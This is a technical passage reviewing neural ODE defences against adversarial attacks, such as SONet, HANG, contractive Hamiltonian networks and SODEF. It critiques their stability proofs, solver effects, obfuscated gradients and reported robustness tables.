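A block with a single x and a single z shows how much this can matter. It has W = 20, and σ is the leaky ReLU, which returns s for positive s and 0.01s for negative s and so is strictly increasing, as the theorem requires. With γ = 0, the input 0 stays at 0. The input −0.1, copied into z as in SONet, makes x positive within 0.05 time units. While x is positive, z rises at a rate of 20x, but the pull of z on x is a hundred times weaker than it would be with equal slopes. At time 1 the output is about 1.0, so a difference of 0.1 has grown tenfold, whereas the proof's bound on the output is 0.14. Damping of γ = 0.01 gives every eigenvalue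 a negative real part but lowers this output by less than 1%.

The proof has another gap, because it bounds the length of one solution while the theorem concerns the distance between two. In a linear system, a bound on length also bounds distance because the difference between two solutions is itself a solution, but in a nonlinear system it need not be.

Part of the theorem still holds if σ(0) = 0 and γ > 0. The sum of S over the entries of (A − γI)u is then a Lyapunov function, since it falls at the rate γ‖σ((A − γI)u)‖². Every solution converges to the origin, so any two solutions eventually come close to each other, and for each input a suitable ε exists at all times. But the argument gives no useful size for ε, and a flow that sends every image to the same point is of little use to a classifier. Later Hamiltonian designs add enough damping to make the flow contractive. In the SONet experiments,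 however, Huang and colleagues set γ to 0 in all blocks unless they said otherwise, so their theorem does not cover the networks they tested. Without damping, the Lyapunov function is conserved. With σ = tanh, for instance, solutions of different size oscillate at different speeds and drift apart, as in the example with H = (q² + p²)²/4.

### Robustness under PGD, CW and SPSA

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a small residual network, ResNet10. In SONet, stable blocks replace the first convolution, all the residual blocks and the final linear layer. SOBlock, a variant that needs less computation, replaces only the first convolution with a stable block. Both used natural training and the adaptive-step solver DOPRI5 with a tolerance of 0.1. The baseline was ResNet10 trained with TRADES, with either a weak or a strong penalty. PGD took steps of 0.003 and started from the unperturbed image.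 The table gives accuracy in per cent for the models with 64 channels, at an l∞ ε of 0.031.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet10, TRADES, weak penalty | 82.74 | 37.64 | 35.78 | 35.78 | 69.97 |
| ResNet10, TRADES, strong penalty | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

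Under PGD alone, SOBlock beat adversarial training by 15 points in clean accuracy and by 11 to 17 points in robust accuracy. But the baseline was weak, and the larger TRADES network that Croce and Hein evaluated did better on both measures, even under AutoAttack. Under an l2 budget of 0.5, SOBlock's lead was narrower, and after 1,000 steps the TRADES network with the weak penalty was slightly ahead, at 58.73% against 57.37%.

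The PGD results already give reason for doubt. Going from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES networks' accuracy by less than 2 points and SONet's by 37, so 20 steps were far too few to find the worst perturbations for SONet. If stability caused the robustness, it is also odd that one stable layer protected the network better than a whole stack of them.

In the last two columns of the table, CW, run for up to 100 iterations, reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, and SPSA reduced it to 11.68% with just 20 iterations and 32 samples each. The CW result means that SOBlock has no robust accuracy at this ε, whatever the reason for PGD's failure. SPSA was much weaker than PGD against the TRADES networks but much stronger against SONet and SOBlock, which is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed. Huang and colleagues reported these results themselves and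 concluded that the robustness came mainly from obfuscated gradients, which they attributed to the adaptive-step solver.

### The solver ablation

To support that diagnosis, they built SOBlock into a larger network, WRN-34-10, and trained it with five solvers. They also trained a version with an ordinary neural ODE block (ODENet), which has no skew-symmetric structure, using three of those solvers. The two fixed-step solvers, Euler and fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4), used a step size of 1. The 71.20% in this table and the 62.35% above come from models with different base networks.

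| Solver | Tolerance | SOBlock, clean | SOBlock, PGD-20 | SOBlock, PGD-1000 | ODENet, PGD-20 | ODENet, PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | fixed step | 94.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RK4 | fixed step | 92.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DOPRI5 | 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
| DOPRI5 | 0.01 | 93.98 | 64.66 | 46.40 | 37.20 | 8.36 |
| DOPRI5 | 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 | 36.19 | 7.75 |
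| BOSH3 | 0.1 | 92.85 | 66.00 | 52.84 | – | – |
| BOSH3 | 0.001 | 92.38 | 65.03 | 55.31 | – | – |
| Adaptive Heun | 0.1 | 92.42 | 61.16 | 55.84 | – | – |
| Adaptive Heun | 0.001 | 92.73 | 57.68 | 45.33 | – | – |

Both kinds of block lost all robustness to PGD with fixed steps and kept some with adaptive steps. The skew-symmetric structure raised the score only with an adaptive solver.

An adaptive solver could mislead PGD because its step sizes depend on the image. At each step, DOPRI5 computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order solution and divides their difference in each component by the tolerance times (1 + |y|), where y is the value of that component. The root mean square of these ratios is the error estimate. If the estimate is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it repeats the step with a smaller step size h. In both cases, it sets the new h by multiplying the old one by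 a safety factor and by the estimate to the power −1/5, within fixed limits. The output therefore depends on the image through both the state and the step sizes. The adjoint method ignores the step sizes because it differentiates the exact solution, which does not depend on them. The output also jumps whenever a small change in the image turns an accepted step into a rejected one.

At a tolerance of 0.1 these effects can be large. For a component of size 0.5, the solver accepts errors of about 0.15 in one step, roughly five times the 0.031 that the attacker may add to a pixel value. This comparison is relevant to SOBlock because its solver works almost directly on the pixels. Huang and colleagues also recorded an ODENet's steps during an attack. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first step ended at time 0.262 after one PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, the end of the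 first step moved from 0.097 to 0.094, and the solver was taking one more step by the end of the attack.

These records confirm that the steps respond to the perturbation, but not that this response makes the gradient inaccurate, since the paper reports no comparison of the computed gradients with accurate ones. Solver error alone does not easily explain the tolerance results. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the permitted error a hundredfold, to about a twentieth of ε, yet SOBlock still had 63.87% robust accuracy under PGD-20. With BOSH3, robust accuracy barely depended on the tolerance.

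The comparison with fixed steps is also confounded, because each row of the table is a separately trained model and the solver therefore influenced the weights as well as the attack. Integration ran from time 0 to time 1, so a fixed step of 1 means a single step, which with Euler and γ = 0 reduces the block to an ordinary residual block. The adaptive solver needed two to four steps for ODENet, so the fixed-step models differ from the others in how accurately they integrate as well as in whether the steps adapt. Fixed steps of 0.01 would have separated these two effects. A more direct test would take one model trained with DOPRI5, compute adversarial images on it using many small fixed steps, and then test them on the same model with its original solver. BPDA makes this kind of substitution. Huang and colleagues also did not run CW or SPSA on the models in this ablation.

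CW succeeded even though its gradients pass through the same solver as PGD's. The two attacks differ mainly in their loss, and the cross-entropy gradient can be tiny where the gradient of CW's margin is not. This difference would matter if the attack computed its gradients by the adjoint method with the same tolerance, because the tolerance is partly absolute. A gradient with entries around 0.00001 passes the error check at 0.001 almost however badly the solver integrates it. This conjecture would explain why stricter tolerances did so little and why CW succeeded, but the published experiments neither confirm nor exclude it. In other designs an attractor could flatten the gradient, but that explanation is unlikely here because a volume-preserving block has no attractor.

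### Hamiltonian graph networks

Zhao and colleagues applied conserved energy to graph data. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can inject new nodes, or add and remove edges, either at test time (evasion) or before training (poisoning).

In HANG, the model of Zhao and colleagues, a linear layer gives each node a position vector and a momentum vector. A small graph network computes a single energy H for the whole graph, and the features follow Hamilton's equations for a time T = 3. The classifier receives the final positions. Zhao and colleagues chose a Hamiltonian flow because it cannot draw the features of all classes together, as a flow with one attracting equilibrium does. They also argue that an attacker who disturbs a few nodes has trouble steering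 them while the energy of the whole graph stays fixed.

Energy conservation is a weak argument for robustness. Energy is conserved along each solution separately, but an attack on the graph changes both the starting state and, because H depends on the edges, the energy function. Conservation is also only one constraint, while the state for Cora, a citation network with 2,708 nodes, has about 350,000 numbers if each node has 64 positions and 64 momenta. Zhao and colleagues claim that conservation keeps the features bounded, because unbounded features would make H grow without limit. This does not follow, because their H is the length of a vector that a linear layer computes from tanh outputs. These lie between −1 and 1, so H stays bounded even if the features do not.

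Their main experiments solve the equations with three Euler steps of size 1, which does not conserve energy. Each step doubles the simplest energy, (q² + p²)/2.

A second version, HANG-quad, uses an energy that is quadratic in the momenta plus a potential U(q), the length of a vector of sines. An equilibrium at a strict local minimum of the potential is Lyapunov-stable if the potential is roughly quadratic there, by a classical theorem of Lagrange and Dirichlet. The sines are meant to provide many such minima, but the length has a kink like that of |x| at 0 wherever all the sines are zero, so the theorem does not apply at those points.

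Zhao and colleagues ran most of their attacks in a black-box setting, computing them on a surrogate model, and added white-box injection attacks in an appendix. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on Cora, where the attacker could inject up to 60 nodes. PGD-GIA attaches the nodes at random and optimises their features with PGD, and TDGIA chooses the edges by looking for weak points in the graph.

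| Model | Clean | PGD-GIA, black-box | PGD-GIA, white-box | TDGIA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.13 | 78.37 | 67.69 | 64.54 |
| HANG-quad | 79.68 | 79.05 | 78.04 | 77.35 |
| GraphCON | 86.27 | 42.81 | 42.09 | 19.01 |
| Standard graph convolutional network | 88.31 | 35.83 | 35.83 | 33.05 |

Both versions of HANG did far better than the other models, and HANG-quad lost almost no accuracy even when the attacker had full access to it. Its clean accuracy was more than eight points lower on Cora, but only a fraction of a point lower on Pubmed, a larger citation network. The accuracy of GraphCON, a model of coupled oscillators that conserves an energy under certain conditions, collapsed under attack, so conserving energy does not predict robustness across these models. Adversarial training still helped HANG, raising its accuracy on Pubmed under white-box PGD-GIA from 68.62% to 88.86%.

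The poisoning tests used graphs in which another attack, Metattack, had altered up to 25% of the edges. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, HANG-quad's accuracy at the highest rate was 86.89%, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points, against 65.80% for HANG and 63.18% for the purpose-built defence Pro-GNN. On Pubmed, poisoning had almost no effect on any neural ODE model in the comparison, including those that do not conserve energy.

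Unlike SONet's results, HANG's do not depend on adaptive steps. On Citeseer, another citation network, HANG kept between 70.57% and 73.59% under black-box PGD-GIA whether Zhao and colleagues solved the equations with Euler, RK4, DOPRI5 or symplectic Euler, a method made for Hamiltonian systems. This also counts against conservation as the explanation, because plain Euler did as well as the method designed to respect it. The result is little evidence about obfuscated gradients, since these attacks never used HANG's own gradients.

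On Cora, HANG-quad's accuracy under black-box PGD-GIA fell from 78.41% with 80 injected nodes to 29.58% with 200, while HANG's fell only from 75.78% to 66.01%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that combining Lyapunov stability with conserved energy helps only against small perturbations. Their results for MetaGIA, which alternates between attacking edges and features, suggest that the attacks were unreliable. HANG-quad's accuracy was 18.21% at 120 nodes but 59.47% at 140, where the edge limit was also higher. An attacker with the larger budget could have reused the smaller attack, so the 59.47% reflects a failed search. HANG-quad's small losses under white-box attack on Cora may have a similar cause. On Citeseer, its accuracy under white-box PGD-GIA (72.21%) was even slightly above its clean accuracy (71.85%).

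An adaptive attack on HANG would address this. In *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*, Eliasof, Murari and colleagues (2023) compared a later model, CSGNN, with HANG, but they copied HANG's published figures instead of attacking it again. CSGNN changes the node features and the edges together through equations designed to be contractive. They write that a defence should ideally come with an adaptive attack and that designing one is generally difficult. They instead used graphs that other researchers had attacked adaptively to break earlier defences, so these attacks test CSGNN only by transfer.

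## Contractive dynamics

A flow that preserves volume cannot shrink perturbations in every direction, so several groups turned to contractive flows, in which the distance between any two solutions decays exponentially. That is, d(t) ≤ C·exp(−ρt)·d(0) for some rate ρ > 0 and constant C. In the Euclidean norm with C = 1, this means the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian is at most −ρ at every state. Some designers choose an equation that is contractive for any weights, while others add a penalty or a correction step that pushes the weights towards contraction.

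### Shrinking the margin with the perturbation

The inequality covers every pair of inputs, including two clean images from different classes. Running dz/dt = −z to time 3 multiplies every difference by exp(−3), or about 0.05. If an attacker moves a feature by 1, that change shrinks to 0.05, but class centres that started 4 apart also end 0.2 apart, so the attack still covers a quarter of the gap. With the decision boundary halfway between the classes, the attacker still has to move the original feature by 2 to change the label. A linear readout can produce the same logits as it would without the flow by multiplying its weights by about 20.

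A similar argument applies to nonlinear flows. Suppose that the distance between solutions can grow at a rate of at most μ. Multiplying every state z(t) by exp(−λt) gives the solution of another differential equation, whose logarithmic norm is lower by λ. If λ exceeds μ, the new flow is contractive, and a readout with weights exp(λT) times larger gives the same logits. Requiring the flow to be contractive therefore does not by itself exclude any classifier. It does restrict the classifier when the design also limits the readout weights or the form of f.

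Letting the rate of contraction depend on the state is not enough to escape this objection. In one dimension, a flow can only move the readout's threshold, as in the two-attractor equation. In two or more dimensions, a nonlinear flow can also bend the decision boundary. Take

du/dt = −u, dv/dt = −v + |u|.

The logarithmic norm is −0.5 wherever the Jacobian exists, so the flow is contractive. At time 3 the second coordinate is exp(−3)·(v(0) + 3|u(0)|). Suppose one class has features at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and the other has a feature at (0, 0). No linear readout can separate the classes before the flow, because the origin lies midway between the other two points. After the flow, the threshold v(3) = 0.15 separates them. An attacker has to move any of the three original points by about 0.95 to change its label, and no classifier could raise this distance above 1 for all three.

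The flow helps even though it shrinks the distance between the classes from 2 to about 0.3. Removing the decay terms −u and −v leaves the boundary unchanged once the threshold is rescaled. The gain comes from the term |u|, which bends the boundary, not from the contraction. So when a contractive network resists attacks better than a plain one, the question is whether contraction changed the boundary that training found.

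### Damped Hamiltonian networks

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, built contraction into the equation by adding damping to a Hamiltonian system:

dz/dt = (J − γI)·[Kᵀσ(Kz + b) + (LᵀL + κI)z].

J is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix, γ is the damping, κ is a small positive constant, and K, L and b are learned. The bracketed expression is the gradient of an energy H. With γ = 0 and constant weights, the flow conserves H. The −γ term moves the state down the gradient of H, which has a single minimum because κ is positive, so it brings solutions together.

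The skew-symmetric part can still push solutions apart for a while. If M is the matrix of second derivatives of H, the symmetric part of JM is (JM − MJ)/2, which is zero only if J and M commute. The proof for SONet overlooked a term of the same kind. Zakwan and colleagues instead calculated how much damping is enough to outweigh it. Let c₁ and c₂ be lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of M, computed from the weights and the largest slope of σ, and let α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁). The flow is contractive with rate ε if

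γ ≥ √[(α² + ε)·‖J‖² / (1 − α² − ε)].

The scalar γ thus sets the rate, and the guarantee holds for any weights as long as γ is large enough. Since the weights change during training, Zakwan and colleagues recompute γ after each update. They have no proof that this procedure converges, but it converged in all their experiments.

The guarantee can be weak in practice. In the MNIST experiments of Zakwan and colleagues, L = 0, κ = 0.0004, ‖J‖ = 1 and σ is tanh. If the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK were 1, the formula would require γ ≈ 25 even for a rate close to zero. In the weakest direction, a perturbation might then decay at a rate of only γκ = 0.01, or about 1% over the 1.2 time units of their deepest network. In the strongest direction, the rate would be about 25, and a forward Euler step of 0.1 would overshoot and make the perturbation 1.5 times as long. The theorem covers the differential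 equation, not the Euler steps that make up the network. Zakwan and colleagues left discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

The first test used six points in the plane, three from each class, and measured how far every point could move in any direction without changing its predicted class. This radius was 0.21 for a plain neural ODE and 0.7 for the contractive one, whose boundary ran further from the points. A test on MNIST added random noise to the test images. The accuracies below are for the 12-layer networks, in per cent.

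| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise, variance 0.05 | Black or white noise in 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 96.86 | 39.13 | 29.80 |
| Undamped Hamiltonian network | 95.23 | 26.79 | 22.75 |
| Contractive Hamiltonian network | 89.76 | 85.68 | 72.82 |

The contractive network was seven points less accurate on clean images but far more accurate on noisy ones. The undamped network did worse than the ResNet, but with 8 layers it did better, so these comparisons depend strongly on depth.

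Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to adversarial attacks. Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 on 784 pixels has a length of about 6.3, but its component along any one direction is typically 0.22. An attacker can put the whole length into the most damaging direction, which to first order does about 28 times as much harm as the noise. Zakwan and colleagues did not test this design against adversarial attacks and listed such tests as future research.

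### Penalties on the Jacobian, weights and filters

Three years later, in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) replaced the special equation with a penalty that suits ordinary convolutional layers. Their condition for contraction is that all eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ + ρI are negative, where J is now the Jacobian of the layer. They call ρ the contraction rate, but the condition bounds the squared distance, so the distance itself shrinks at a rate of ρ/2. The most direct penalty computes the largest eigenvalue of this matrix for every training image at every time step and adds it to the loss whenever it is positive. This takes a lot of computation, and it constrains the flow only near the trajectories of the training images.

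A cheaper penalty uses only the weights. For a layer dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), where σ has slopes between 0.1 and 1, the flow is contractive if every unit i satisfies

0.2·Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|) < −ρ.

This follows from Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In a convolutional layer, W has thousands of rows, but its diagonal entries are the centre elements of the filters that connect each channel to itself. The absolute values of the filter elements also bound the sums of the off-diagonal entries. Zakwan and colleagues therefore penalise the filters without forming W.

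At ρ = 2, the value the paper uses, the condition requires each centre element to be below −10 even if all other weights are zero, and every unit of other absolute weight lowers this limit by 5. Filters that satisfy the condition make each feature decay on its own with little mixing, which is close to the uniform shrinkage that leaves labels unchanged. However, the penalty is only one term in the loss, and the paper does not report whether the trained filters satisfied the condition.

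The test network had one convolution, an ODE layer with T = 0.1 solved in ten Euler steps, and a linear readout. With ρ = 2, the penalty is meant to multiply distances by exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. Zakwan and colleagues trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without it on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent under l∞ attacks.

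| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain | 98 | 42 | 91 | 63 | 36 |
| MNIST | With penalty | 98 | 68 | 95 | 86 | 66 |
| FashionMNIST | Plain | 88 | 13 | 62 | 29 | 11 |
| FashionMNIST | With penalty | 88 | 28 | 71 | 47 | 26 |

The penalty raised accuracy on perturbed images by up to 30 points without reducing clean accuracy. Shrinkage probably does not explain the gain. Zakwan and colleagues varied ρ from 0.1 to 15 on MNIST, which changes the target factor from 0.995 to 0.47, and found little change in mean accuracy on clean images, under noise or under FGSM. If shrinkage caused the gain, stronger shrinkage should have increased it. A readout that adjusts to the scale of its input would give this flat result. The gain may instead arise because the penalty, whatever the value of ρ, discourages the large filters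 with which a plain network stretches some perturbations, but they did not test this.

An l∞ size of 0.03 is also very small for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, as does most later work on MNIST. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other before classification would remove nearly every perturbation of 0.03. The network with the penalty misclassified about a third of the digits under perturbations of this size.

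### The check for obfuscated gradients

To test whether the penalty merely hid the gradients, Zakwan and colleagues generated adversarial examples on plain networks with the same architecture and used them to attack the penalised networks. At a perturbation size of 0.03, the penalised networks were 89.3% accurate on the transferred PGD examples and 64.9% accurate under direct PGD attack. For FGSM, the figures were 88.3% and 68.0%. They concluded that the robustness did not come from obfuscated gradients.

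The white-box attack is stronger than the black-box one, so the result lacks one warning sign of uninformative gradients. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, whose gradients are informative, shows the same order. But a transfer attack can expose hidden weaknesses only if the surrogate shares them. A plain network is a poor surrogate here because its adversarial examples exploit its own weaknesses, which the penalty may have removed from the penalised network. If the penalised network had other weaknesses that its own gradients failed to reveal, the transferred examples would probably miss them too, and the white-box attack would still appear stronger.

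The k-winners-take-all network shows how this could happen. Gradient attacks on it missed many adversarial examples that the Square Attack found, so a transfer attack weaker than those gradient attacks would have wrongly suggested that the network's gradients were reliable. A stronger check would run the Square Attack or SPSA, give PGD more steps and a margin loss, and use penalised networks trained from other random seeds as surrogates.

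These results are less suspect than SONet's. The solver uses ten fixed steps, so image-dependent step sizes don't disturb the gradient, and PGD is slightly stronger than FGSM, as expected. The 64.9% may well be close to the true robust accuracy, but it is still an upper bound, measured at a small attack size.

### Correcting the weight matrix

Gershgorin's condition is sufficient for contraction but often much stricter than necessary. Guglielmi and colleagues instead look for the exact worst case over the activation slopes. For dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), the Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of σ at the current state. The flow is contractive if μ₂(DA) is negative for every D that the activation function allows. Checking A alone is not enough. For A = [[−2, 1], [2, −3]], the logarithmic norm μ₂(A) is −0.92, but μ₂(DA) becomes positive if the first slope falls below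 0.202 while the second is 1.

Their algorithm has two levels. The inner level fixes a smallest slope m and searches for the D, with entries between m and 1, that maximizes μ₂(DA). If x is the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, increasing the slope dᵢ changes that eigenvalue at the rate xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ. The algorithm follows this gradient until no permitted change raises the eigenvalue, and usually ends with every slope equal to m or 1. The outer level adjusts m by Newton's method until the largest μ₂(DA) is zero, which takes about five rounds. The inner search can stop at a local maximum, so even if a matrix passes the check, another D may give a larger μ₂(DA).

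For their classifier, Guglielmi and colleagues used an activation function whose slope never falls below 0.1. A larger minimum slope would make contraction easier, but it would also make the function closer to linear and reduce accuracy. After every training step, if the computed m is above 0.1, they replace A with A − cI, where c is the smallest multiple of a fixed increment that restores non-expansive behaviour.

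The network reduces an MNIST image to 64 features, runs the ODE for one time unit and applies a linear readout. The table gives percentage accuracy under FGSM, the only attack in the paper.

| Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.02 | FGSM, 0.04 | FGSM, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 97.07 | 89.27 | 65.59 | 34.30 |
| Shifted weight matrix | 96.84 | 91.88 | 80.49 | 57.69 |
| SODEF | 97.07 | 89.32 | 67.21 | 38.93 |
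| dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) | 93.21 | 81.96 | 63.81 | 35.65 |

The shifted network gained 23 points at the largest size and lost almost no accuracy on clean images. The gain remained with coarse Euler steps of 0.33, where accuracy at 0.06 was still 63.54%. The equation in the last row has the Jacobian −AᵀDA, so its flow never increases the distance between two points, whatever A is. The network that uses it still resisted FGSM no better than the plain network, although the paper placed no limit on the readout weights of either.

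De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, drop the requirement that distances never grow, because they found that it reduces accuracy too much. They instead set a target δ, which may be positive, for the worst-case logarithmic norm, so that distances grow by a factor of at most exp(δT). They then look for the smallest change Δ to the weight matrix, in the Frobenius norm, that meets the target.

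The search writes Δ = εE, where E has norm 1. With ε fixed, an inner loop changes E step by step to reduce how far eigenvalues of the symmetric part of D(A + εE) exceed δ. Along the way, it updates the worst D by switching slopes between 0.1 and 1 according to the sign of the gradient. An outer loop then increases ε by a Newton-type rule until no eigenvalue exceeds δ. The search takes a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and several minutes for a 1000 × 1000 matrix.

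De Marinis and colleagues first train the whole network normally, then correct A and freeze it. They then retrain the remaining weights, holding the norms of the earlier layers at their previous values and the norm of the readout at 1. This doubles the training time, but the readout weights can no longer be scaled up to cancel the effect of the flow, as they are in the rescaling argument. Since the product of the layer norms and exp(δ) bounds the sensitivity of the whole network, training can raise the network's confidence only by separating the classes better within that limit.

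The experiments compare the method with the shift by a multiple of the identity and with the vector field −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) on four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM at the largest perturbation size tested, both in per cent.

| Dataset, FGSM size | Plain | −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) | Identity shift | Minimal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
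| MNIST, 0.12 | 97.67 / 6.20 | 90.20 / 43.72 | 91.01 / 44.03 | 97.72 / 46.89 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.06 | 88.24 / 10.94 | 83.32 / 41.43 | 84.04 / 45.97 | 88.44 / 43.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.006 | 74.62 / 32.11 | 75.15 / 41.03 | 75.13 / 43.30 | 76.23 / 47.27 |
| SVHN, 0.012 | 91.73 / 28.20 | 90.71 / 47.86 | 91.57 / 48.17 | 92.18 / 53.25 |

All three constrained networks did much better than the plain one, but only the network with the minimal change kept its clean accuracy on every dataset. That network was not always the most robust. On FashionMNIST, a variant that changes only the diagonal of A reached 53.01% robust accuracy, nine points more than the unrestricted version.

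On MNIST at FGSM size 0.06, the classifier using −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) kept 35.65% accuracy in the 2024 paper and 74.51% in the 2025 paper, although the layer sizes were the same. The difference must come from the training or the surrounding layers. A fixed readout norm could explain it, but De Marinis and colleagues do not state whether they imposed one on their comparison networks.

De Marinis and colleagues tested only weak, single-step attacks, FGSM and its l2 counterpart, FGM. They also chose δ by cross-validation separately for each attack size, which a defender would not know in advance. On CIFAR-10, their largest l∞ perturbation was 0.006, about 1.5 of the 255 brightness levels and a fifth of the usual budget. The TRADES network keeps 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack at the full budget, while the corrected network keeps 47.27% under a single-step attack at a fifth of it. The TRADES network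 is much larger, so the comparison gives little evidence of the method's value for networks of equal size.

### Penalising finite-time Lyapunov exponents

A worst-case bound treats all states alike, including those that no image reaches. Kuehn and Wöhrer instead penalise the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent, λ, at the training points. They compute it from the product of the Jacobians of the successive Euler steps. Their loss is the ordinary one plus

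γ · average over training points of max{λ over the interval from 0 to T₁, δ}.

With their settings of γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the penalty has no gradient when the exponent is below 0.05. A perturbation can therefore still grow by about 10% over T₁ = 2, so the penalty limits stretching but does not reward contraction.

Their half-moon models took 100 Euler steps up to time 10. Penalising the whole interval failed because the readout compensated for the weaker flow, an example of the margin objection in a trained model. They applied the penalty only up to T₁ = 2 because the unpenalised model did most of its straightening of the curved boundary early on. The ridge of large exponents near the origin then disappeared, while the model still separated the training data. The shorter interval also reduced computation. The penalty contains derivatives of the flow, which training has to differentiate again,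 but only through the first 20 steps instead of all 100.

The loss penalises the exponents only at training points, but the largest exponents form a ridge along the boundary between the classes, where a well-separated dataset has few points. The penalty therefore acts on this ridge indirectly. Kuehn and Wöhrer describe their experiments as a qualitative study of a toy problem. For higher-dimensional states, they expect penalising a few of the largest exponents to be reasonable.

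## Stable equilibrium points for each class

A contractive flow has at most one equilibrium point, so it cannot draw the features of different classes to different points. SODEF, by Kang and colleagues, requires contraction only near the features of the training images, so each class can have at least one attracting equilibrium point. A special readout is meant to keep the points of different classes apart.

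### A readout with equal angles

SODEF passes the extractor's output z(0) through dz/dt = f(z), where f is a network with two fully connected layers, and computes the logits as Vᵀz(T). The columns v₁, …, v_L of V are unit vectors, one for each of the L classes, and stay fixed during training. Kang and colleagues chose them to minimize the largest cosine between any two.

For unit vectors v₁, …, v_L, the squared length of v₁ + … + v_L equals L plus the cosines of all L(L − 1) ordered pairs. This squared length cannot be negative, so if no cosine exceeds a, then 0 ≤ L + L(L − 1)a, which gives a ≥ 1/(1 − L). Vectors from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners reach this bound. Kang and colleagues construct them by taking the L × L matrix with ones on the diagonal and 1/(1 − L) elsewhere, factoring it as MᵀM using its eigenvectors, and placing the columns of M in the feature space.

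With ten classes, the cosine between any two class vectors is −1/9, an angle of 96.4°, so they are only slightly better separated than perpendicular vectors. If the flow takes an image of class l to s·v_l, the state must move 0.745s to reach the boundary with another class, against 0.707s for perpendicular vectors. With 100 classes the angle is 90.6° and the advantage almost disappears. The fixed scale of V may matter more. In the contractive designs, training could cancel the shrinkage by enlarging the readout weights. It cannot do so here, although a trainable extractor can still produce larger features.

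Kang and colleagues also tested this readout without the stability conditions. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of 0.1, it raised a plain neural ODE's accuracy from 12.9% to 47.6% under FGSM but only from 7.8% to 14.7% under PGD. On MNIST at 0.3, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 52.8% under FGSM and stayed at 0.3% under PGD. Most of the gain therefore held only against FGSM, a single-step attack. The readout helped more with TisODE, an earlier defence that penalises the size of f so that states barely move, raising its accuracy on MNIST under PGD from 0.4% to 20.2%.

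### Diagonal dominance

Let J be the Jacobian of f at a feature z(0). SODEF imposes three conditions, all on averages over the distribution of features:

- the average of ‖f(z(0))‖ is below a small constant ε;
- for every coordinate i, the average of Jᵢᵢ is negative;
- for every coordinate i, the average of |Jᵢᵢ| − Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ| is positive.

The bound on f is meant to keep the features close to equilibrium points. The conditions on J are meant to make it strictly diagonally dominant, so that each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By the Levy–Desplanques theorem, all eigenvalues of a strictly diagonally dominant matrix with a negative diagonal have negative real parts. Kang and colleagues chose this test because finding the eigenvalues of a large matrix takes a lot of computation.

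Dominance at a point also has a stronger consequence than negative eigenvalues. Take two nearby solutions, let d be their difference, and let i be the coordinate in which |dᵢ| is largest. Every other |dⱼ| is at most |dᵢ|, so |dᵢ| grows at a rate of at most

(Jᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ|)·|dᵢ|.

The logarithmic norm of J for the l∞ norm is the largest value of the bracket over all rows. It is negative exactly when J has a negative diagonal and strictly diagonally dominant rows. If J satisfies this at an equilibrium point, by continuity there is a box around the point in which the flow is contractive in the l∞ norm, so the largest coordinate difference between two trajectories shrinks from the start. The matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has negative eigenvalues but lets perturbations grow at first. It fails the condition because the bracket for its first row is −1 + 10 = 9.

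The norm here applies to features and is unrelated to an l∞ budget on pixels. Euclidean distances can still grow temporarily. For example, the matrix [[−10, 9], [0, −1]] passes the test because both rows give −1, but its Euclidean logarithmic norm is about 0.86. With n features, converting between the norms adds a factor of up to √n, which is about 25 for the 640-feature extractor in one of SODEF's main experiments.

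Dominance must also fail somewhere on the line between any two equilibrium points a and b. If it held along the whole line, the average Jacobian there would be strictly dominant and therefore invertible. But multiplying that average by b − a gives f(b) − f(a), which is zero. The condition can therefore protect the area around each attractor but not the whole path from one class to another, along which an attacker tries to move the feature.

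### What the training loss enforces

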